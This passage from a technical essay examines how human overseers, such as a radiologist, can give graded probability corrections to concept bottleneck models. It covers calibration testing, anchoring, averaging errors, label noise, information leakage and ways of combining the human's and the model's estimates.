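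Those who did use the feature may have benefited. On the birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. Leaving out the people who never changed anything raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% of those who saw only the model's answer. More motivated people may have been more willing to click, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out people who never changed anything made no comparable difference with the emails.

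The study does not show how people give graded corrections, because participants could only switch a concept on or off, with a second click restoring the model's original value. The researchers chose this design partly because they feared that people would not know what an intermediate value meant. The instructions invited participants to explore how the answer changed and also to set the concepts to match their own assessment, so a recorded change could have served either purpose. The only bonus was for classifying the items correctly, so participants had no separate financial reason to get the concepts right.

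Selective correction also complicates testing the radiologist's calibration. Suppose that a finding is present on half of all films, and that the radiologist and the model are both calibrated and have independent evidence. Over all the films she rates at 70%, the finding is present on 70%. But on those that the model rates at 20%, the odds are 7/3 × 1/4, a probability of only 37%, which is closer to the model's rating than to hers. If she corrects only the values she strongly disagrees with, most of her corrections will be cases like these. She could therefore pass Cooke's test on a full set of films and still be badly overconfident in her corrections. The effect is weaker when she and the model rely on the same evidence, as they partly do with an X-ray.

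### Recording beliefs separately from corrections

The most direct remedy is to ask the overseer for her probability before she sees the model's. This prevents anchoring, and the experiment on chest X-rays suggests that it would reduce accuracy very little, since seeing the AI's numbers did not help radiologists on average. Software can then combine the two probabilities. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's, the result was more accurate than the AI alone and than 86% of the radiologists. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless people learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better.

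Even when asked first, an overseer who knows that a formula will average her number with the model's can exaggerate to offset the averaging. Agarwal and colleagues mention that radiologists might respond strategically to such a system but leave the question for future work.

Hiding the model's diagnosis until she has answered makes this harder, because she can't keep adjusting her number until the diagnosis comes out as she wants. Boutilier notes that keeping the decision rule secret reduces the incentive to misreport without removing it. The radiologist still knows that a lesion makes cancer more likely, so she knows which way to push her number, even if not how far. Hiding the diagnosis permanently would also defeat much of the purpose of a concept model, which is to let her see how the diagnosis responds to changes.

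The interface could instead have two separate controls. One would record the doctor's answer to the question "How likely is it that this film shows a lung lesion?" The other would be sliders for trying out changes, which the software would not save as labels. She would have to answer the question first, because otherwise she could use the sliders to find the value that gives the diagnosis she wants and then enter it as her belief. A third control could let her overrule the diagnosis directly, as the "defer" design of Pugnana and colleagues allows on some cases. A doctor who thinks the model underestimates cancer in smokers could then correct the diagnosis without claiming to see a lesion.

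The clinic still doesn't know what she thinks of the concepts she doesn't mention. To find out, it could ask her about a few randomly chosen concepts on each film before showing her any of the model's values. Her answers would not depend on which values she happened to notice, so the clinic could use them to test her calibration and to estimate how often she disagrees with values she normally leaves alone. Asking her about every concept on every film would take away most of the time the model is supposed to save.

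Simple random sampling would be slow for rare findings. The chest X-ray model by Rafferty and colleagues has 11 concepts. Asking about two per film would give about 91 answers on lung lesions from 500 films, and fewer than four of those answers would be about a film that shows one. The clinic could ask about lesions more often on films where the model rates one as likely, and give those answers less weight in the analysis to compensate. But the overseer might notice that the question tends to come up on suspicious films, and raise her estimate whenever she sees it. The clinic could avoid giving her that clue by setting aside a few sessions for films with known answers.

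## Whether a concept model can use a graded correction

Suppose the radiologist puts the probability of a lung lesion at 70% before she sees the model's estimate, and her record shows that about 70% of the findings she rates this way are real. The clinic enters 0.7 as the value of "lung lesion", and the model recomputes the diagnosis. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because developers rarely design the part of a concept model that predicts the diagnosis from the concepts to take a person's probability as input.

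### What the number means inside the model

The earlier examples treated each concept value as a probability between 0 and 1, but many models use other values. Some concept bottlenecks pass on log-odds (logits), which have no maximum that could represent a certain yes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that Koh and colleagues worked around this by entering the 95th percentile of the values the encoder gave that concept in training to mean yes, and the 5th percentile to mean no.

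This rule gives no value to enter for an answer of 70%. Suppose the two percentiles are −8 and 2, as they might be for a rare finding. A developer could enter −1, which is 70% of the way from −8 to 2, but log-odds of −1 correspond to a 27% chance of a lesion. Converting 70% to log-odds would instead give 0.85. Even a plain yes from the radiologist would count as evidence against a lesion if the encoder had already output 3, because the correction would lower the value to 2.

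Other designs have no concept probability that a correction could replace. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a correction adds a positive amount to a concept's activation, and in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), it subtracts a positive amount. Neither procedure determines how large a change would express a probability of 70%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested an older design whose activations imitate similarity scores between images and phrases. Entering the reference values of 50 concepts lowered that model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.7% to 77.8%.

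### Averaging before or after the prediction

Even when the slot does hold a probability, entering 0.7 usually leads to the wrong calculation. A lesion is either present or absent. If the label predictor *f* gives the correct risk of malignancy in each case, and all other concepts are known, a radiologist who is 70% sure of a lesion should arrive at

0.7 × *f*(1) + 0.3 × *f*(0).

The model calculates *f*(0.7) instead, which is the risk for a patient with seven tenths of a lesion. The two results agree if *f* is a straight line, but the usual logistic function is S-shaped. Suppose the log-odds of malignancy are −3 + 6*c*, where *c* is the value for "lung lesion". The risk is 95% with a lesion and 5% without one, so the correct average is 68%, but entering 0.7 gives 77%.

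The error can also go the other way. In the earlier invented example, the log-odds were −3 + 4*c*, and entering 0.7 gave a 45% risk, but the correct average is 53%. A clinic that orders a CT scan when the risk reaches 50% should therefore scan this patient, but it wouldn't if it relied on the model's output.

| Probability of a lesion | −3 + 6*c*: entered directly | −3 + 6*c*: averaged | −3 + 4*c*: entered directly | −3 + 4*c*: averaged |
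|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 27% | 39% |
| 70% | 77% | 68% | 45% | 53% |
| 90% | 92% | 86% | 65% | 66% |

The training method affects how serious the problem is. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, point out that in independent training, *f* learns from true yes-or-no values but then receives graded ones. Its training data contain no values such as 0.7, so its output for them depends only on the shape of the function that the developer chose.

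After sequential training, *f*(0.7) reflects the images that the encoder rated at 0.7, so it may be wrong for a 0.7 from the radiologist. If the encoder is overconfident and only half of the images it rates at 0.7 show a lesion, *f* learns to treat 0.7 as an even chance. It will then give too little weight to a calibrated 0.7 from the radiologist.

### Findings that occur together

A list of separate probabilities also leaves out how the findings are related. Suppose two findings each have a probability of 50%. The probability that both are present is 50% if they always occur together, 25% if they are independent, and 0% if one rules out the other. If a disease has a 90% probability when both findings are present and 10% otherwise, its overall probability is 50%, 30% or 10% in these three cases, but the radiologist would enter the same two numbers in each.

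This problem often arises with bird concepts, because models trained on CUB have a separate value for each beak shape. Suppose an annotator thinks a beak is 70% likely to be dagger-shaped and 30% likely to be pointed, with no other possibility. If the software treats these two numbers as independent, it gives a 21% chance that the beak has both shapes and a 21% chance that it has neither, so 42% of the probability goes to outcomes she has ruled out.

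### How models coped with uncertain corrections

Collins and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models on four kinds of uncertainty, two simulated and two from real annotators. In the first test, each example consisted of ten small images of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the model had to count the ones. Each image's digit was a concept. The researchers blended each digit with one of the opposite kind and softened its label to match, using a parameter *δ* between 0 and 1. The label for a 0 was a random number between 0 and *δ*, and the label for a 1 was a random number between 1 − *δ* and 1.

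Models that had trained only on clear digits gained significantly less from uncertain corrections, even at low values of *δ*. For concept embedding models, the drop was particularly sharp at 0.6. Training with *δ* at 0.2 or 0.4 made them better at using corrections with *δ* at 0.4 or 0.6, but too much softening during training did harm.

However, these soft labels were not calibrated probabilities. When *δ* is 0.4, every 0 has a label below 0.4 and every 1 has a label above 0.6, so rounding would recover every digit. A calibrated person who knew this would never say 30%. The corrections contained all the information the model needed, but it did worse because it had never encountered blurred digits or intermediate values.

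In a harder version, the models were trained on labels for only half the digits. Corrections then made the plain bottleneck less accurate, especially when the corrections were uncertain. Concept embedding models did better, which matters because real concept lists are often incomplete.

The second test used CheXpert X-rays. The models predicted from 13 findings whether an X-ray had the label "No Finding". With the same artificial softening, corrections again helped less as the doubt increased, and training on softened labels recovered some of the benefit.

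The researchers also tried different values for the findings that CheXpert itself marks as uncertain. When correcting the model, entering a value above 0 for these findings worked better than entering 0, because it distinguished uncertain findings from absent ones. Changing their value in the training labels made little difference, partly because only about 5% of the labels were uncertain. So a graded correction can help even a model with no special preparation, at least compared with recording uncertain findings as absent.

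For the third test, Collins and colleagues used the original CUB annotators' ratings of "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". The results depended heavily on how the researchers turned these words into probabilities. Spreading an annotator's doubt over every option in a group, instead of a few plausible ones, could make corrections much less useful. Corrections worked much better when the researchers averaged the labels of all annotators for a species than when they used one annotator's labels for one photograph.

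Training on the averaged soft labels made models better at handling both kinds of correction. But averaging over a species removes real differences between photographs along with annotators' mistakes.

The last test used CUB-S, the probabilities that online workers gave for bird photographs. The models performed poorly with these corrections, and training on soft labels from the older CUB ratings only partly solved the problem. Some of the workers' uncertain answers corrected the predicted species, while others introduced an error. Which answers helped depended on the bird and the concept, even after training on soft labels.

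CUB-S is the most realistic of the four tests, but it can't show whether the workers' mistakes or the models' handling of graded values did more harm. The workers were not bird experts, a few were very badly calibrated, and the researchers had favoured photographs that the models got wrong. Together, the four tests give good reason to distrust ordinary concept models with graded values. But none of them used corrections known to be calibrated, so they don't measure how much a calibrated radiologist's probabilities would help.

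### Mistakes in the training labels

Many concept models also learn from labels that contain mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks, 72 of which use the CUB dataset. They found noisy concept labels in at least six of the ten most popular datasets.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage by flipping a random share of the yes-or-no concept labels before training. These are their results for CUB:

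| Concept labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly | Species correct after fixing every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Most of the damage doesn't show up in the average concept accuracy, because the errors are concentrated in certain concepts. With 20% of the labels flipped, the models were 99% accurate on most concepts but only 66% accurate on a vulnerable group that made up roughly a quarter of the concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction all belonged to this group. Bad training labels also damage *f*, so at high noise levels even an overseer who corrects every concept perfectly can't restore accuracy to that of a model trained on clean labels.

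Park and colleagues also entered wrong corrections on purpose. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few wrong corrections, but models trained on noisy labels became much less accurate after even slight errors. A clinic with unreliable training labels therefore has more reason to worry about mistakes in its radiologist's corrections.

Correcting the concepts the model was least sure about helped much more than correcting concepts at random. At 20% noise, five random corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five least certain concepts raised it to 71.2%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours settings where small changes in the model barely increase its errors, raised accuracy before any corrections to 54.2%. Ten well-chosen corrections then raised it to 85.1%.

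Random flips damage the labels for rare concepts more than most human errors would. If 4% of films show a lesion and 20% of the labels are flipped, 22% of the films are labelled as showing one, and only one in seven of those labels is right. No radiologist would produce so many false alarms. Annotators also make mistakes that random flips don't imitate, such as all overlooking the same colour.

The study did not test soft labels, but the cross-entropy loss suggests when they would help. If a fifth of the labels for a concept are randomly wrong, the average training loss is the same as if every true yes were labelled 0.8 and every true no 0.2. Softening every label equally would remove some randomness but add no information about which labels are wrong. Soft labels are more valuable when annotators express more doubt about the photographs they are more likely to get wrong, as calibrated annotators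 with some skill would.

### Information hidden in concept values

A model can also respond badly to a correction because its concept values encode information besides the concept, which researchers call information leakage. During joint training, an encoder might learn to output 0.71 for lesions in patients with one disease and 0.74 for those in patients with another. The label predictor could then use the second decimal to distinguish the diseases. Overwriting the value with 0.7 or 1 erases this information, so the diagnosis may get worse even though the correction was right.

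*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A model's value for a concept, *Ĉ*, leaks information about the task if it shares more information with the final label, *Y*, than the true concept, *C*, does, so that I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*). It can leak information about other concepts in the same way.

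*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* found that the accuracy of jointly trained models with graded values dipped partway through a series of true corrections, and attributed this to leakage. One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but the drop was small in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. The hard version classified 67.3% of the CUB birds correctly and the soft version 67.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the figures were 38.0% and 39.3%.

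Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists nearly always omit something that the label depends on, so a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot be accurate. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the concept list leaves out and the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that a correction changes. A correction then replaces the concept without destroying the other information.

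To encourage a model to use corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the final label when all concepts have their true values. In one experiment, models learned only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A strict bottleneck with independent training classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 extra, unlabelled values reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well, and corrections improved it too.

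The hybrid model also used the concepts in much the same way as the strict one. On average, about 4.3 of the hybrid model's five most important inputs for a species were also in the strict model's top five. The overlap was 4.5 between two strict models that differed only in their random starting points, and 2.0 when the hybrid model was trained without the extra loss term.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can inspect its reasoning, because a radiologist can't read the 500 extra values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with missing concepts can't fully explain the diagnosis either, and is less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that some leaky models stop responding to corrections, and that leakage can make corrections less reliable when new data differ from the training data.

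The defence does not fully cover graded corrections, because the extra loss term trains the model only on true values of 0 or 1. When the input is 1, meaning a lesion is certainly present, *f* can ignore any information about lesions in the extra values. If the radiologist enters 0.7, that information still matters, but *f* has not been trained to weigh it against her number.

### Averaging over possible findings

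The most direct remedy for the averaging error is to keep every concept at 0 or 1 and average the predictions. A stochastic concept bottleneck does this by drawing many lists that mark each concept as present or absent, predicting the label from each list and averaging the results. If 70 of 100 lists include a lesion, the result is close to the correct average, which gives 70% of the weight to predictions made with a lesion present. If the lists also preserve the relations between concepts, they solve the problem of findings that occur together.

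Vandenhirtz and colleagues represent these relations with a multivariate normal distribution over the concepts' log-odds. When a person corrects one concept, the expected log-odds of a related concept become

old value + (covariance / variance of the corrected concept) × (change in the corrected concept).

Suppose the model gives both "mainly yellow" and "yellow belly" log-odds of −1, a probability of about 27%, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Someone then confirms that the bird is mainly yellow. The software raises the log-odds of "mainly yellow" by 2.58 standard deviations, the most a 99% confidence region allows, to 1.58. Because of the covariance, the log-odds of "yellow belly" rise by 0.8 × 2.58 to 1.06, a probability of about 74%.

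The method accepts only yes or no, but a developer could extend it to graded answers without retraining the model. If a radiologist were 70% sure that a concept was present, the software would run the model once with yes and once with no, then weight the two diagnoses by 0.7 and 0.3. Related concepts would adjust correctly in each run. Each further graded answer doubles the number of runs, so ten would need 1,024, and the software would have to sample combinations of answers instead of running them all. It would also need information about how the radiologist's doubts are related, for example whether one faint shadow makes her unsure about both a mass and nodular disease.

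*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises the stochastic design for updating related concepts from a single estimated value instead of from the answer. When the corrected concept is very uncertain, the update is large and can move other concepts in the wrong direction. The paper replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical concept profiles, such as "black all over", that the model learns. A correction raises the probability of the profiles that fit it, and simple multiplication gives the exact update. After five true corrections on CUB, this model identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for a hard bottleneck.

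The profiles also let the model account for overseer error. Suppose a bird is equally likely to fit a black profile, in which 95% of birds have a black crown and 90% a black throat, or a pale profile, in which 5% have a black crown and 10% a black throat. An overseer reports a black crown. If the model treats the answer as certain, the probability of the black profile rises from 50% to 95%, and that of a black throat from 50% to 86%. If the model assumes the overseer is wrong one time in five, these probabilities rise to only 77% and 72%. An answer that conflicts with several others changes the probabilities little.

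The paper tested this by flipping a share of the simulated answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over a full series of corrections, from no concepts corrected to all of them.

| Model and treatment of answers | Birds, 10% wrong | Birds, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck, answers entered as 0 or 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Hard bottleneck, answers softened | 83.4% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 74.6% |
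| Stochastic model, answers entered as 0 or 1 | 94.2% | 82.7% | 75.9% | 67.1% |
| Stochastic model, answers softened | 91.1% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Latent class model, answers fully trusted | 95.9% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Latent class model, answers weighed | 97.4% | 93.7% | 81.5% | 78.5% |

"Softened" means that the software entered 0.9 or 0.8 instead of 1, and 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0. These numbers matched how reliable the answers were, yet they made the hard bottleneck much worse on birds. If the label predictor adds up weighted concept values, softening may have hurt it in two ways. Changing every 1 to 0.8 and every 0 to 0.2 shrinks the differences between pictures to 60% of their size. It also adds a fifth of the sum of each species' weights to that species' score, whatever the picture shows, which favors some species over others.

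The latent class model used the same error rates and improved in all four settings, which is the clearest evidence so far that how a model uses doubt matters as much as the doubt itself. But the test favoured this model because the simulated person made independent errors at a known, constant rate. A radiologist's errors cluster on difficult films, and her doubt changes from one film to the next.

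### Ranges and separate measures of doubt

A single probability can't show whether the radiologist says 50% because the film is unclear or because she has little experience with such films. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a model's own predictions. The model gives each concept a range of probabilities based on how far several internal predictors disagree. A separate output, trained on disagreement between annotators where those data exist, estimates how ambiguous the input is. The developer should collect more data if only the predictors disagree, and have a person review the input if it is ambiguous.

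An overseer could also give a range, as the IDEA protocol asks people to do. If she puts the chance of a lesion between 60% and 80%, the software can calculate the average diagnosis at each end. With log-odds of −3 + 4*c*, the risk of malignancy lies between 46% and 59%. The clinic's 50% threshold for a CT scan falls inside that range, so a second opinion on the lesion could change the decision. With −3 + 6*c*, the range is 59% to 77%, and the clinic would order the scan either way. This would be a new use of such models, and a clinic would still need to check how often the true frequencies fall inside her ranges.

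Another possibility is to let her tell the model how reliable its own value is. In *ReCBM* (2026), each concept has a probability and a separate measure of uncertainty. The researchers reversed some of the model's concept predictions, then marked the wrong ones as uncertain and the right ones as certain without changing the probabilities. This alone improved predictions of both the concepts and the final label on three datasets, including CUB. But the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, and a real overseer often would not.

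### Combining the two opinions

Overwriting the model's value also throws away whatever the encoder saw. If the radiologist's evidence and the model's are independent once the truth is fixed, and both are calibrated, the correct combination is

combined odds = (her odds × the model's odds) / base-rate odds.

Suppose the model gives 80%, the radiologist gives 70%, and half of all such films show a lesion. Multiplying the odds, 4 and 7/3, gives 9.3, or a probability of about 90%. This is higher than either opinion because each adds evidence that the other lacks. A weighted average, as in Cooke's method, would stay between 70% and 80%.

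The combined probability depends heavily on the base rate. In the running example, the model gives 20% and the radiologist 70%. The combined probability is 37% if the base rate is 50%, but 93% if the base rate is 4%, because even the model's 20% is then five times the base rate and therefore strong evidence for a lesion.

The formula double-counts evidence if the radiologist has already seen the model's number, which is one more reason to record hers first. If she saw the model's 80%, took it fully into account and still said 70%, the right answer is 70%, not the 90% the formula gives.

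Even if she answers first, her estimate and the encoder's come from the same film, so their evidence overlaps. A statistician can allow for this by using films with known answers to fit one weight for her estimates and another for the encoder's. If both weights were 0.6 in the even-odds example, the combined probability would be 79% instead of 90%. Statistical combination succeeded in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, which suggests that this approach can work, although their AI was not a concept model.

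The combined probability then has to be entered into the concept model correctly. If the log-odds of malignancy are −3 + 6*c*, setting *c* to 0.9 would give a 92% risk, while averaging the predictions for "present" and "absent" with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 86%.
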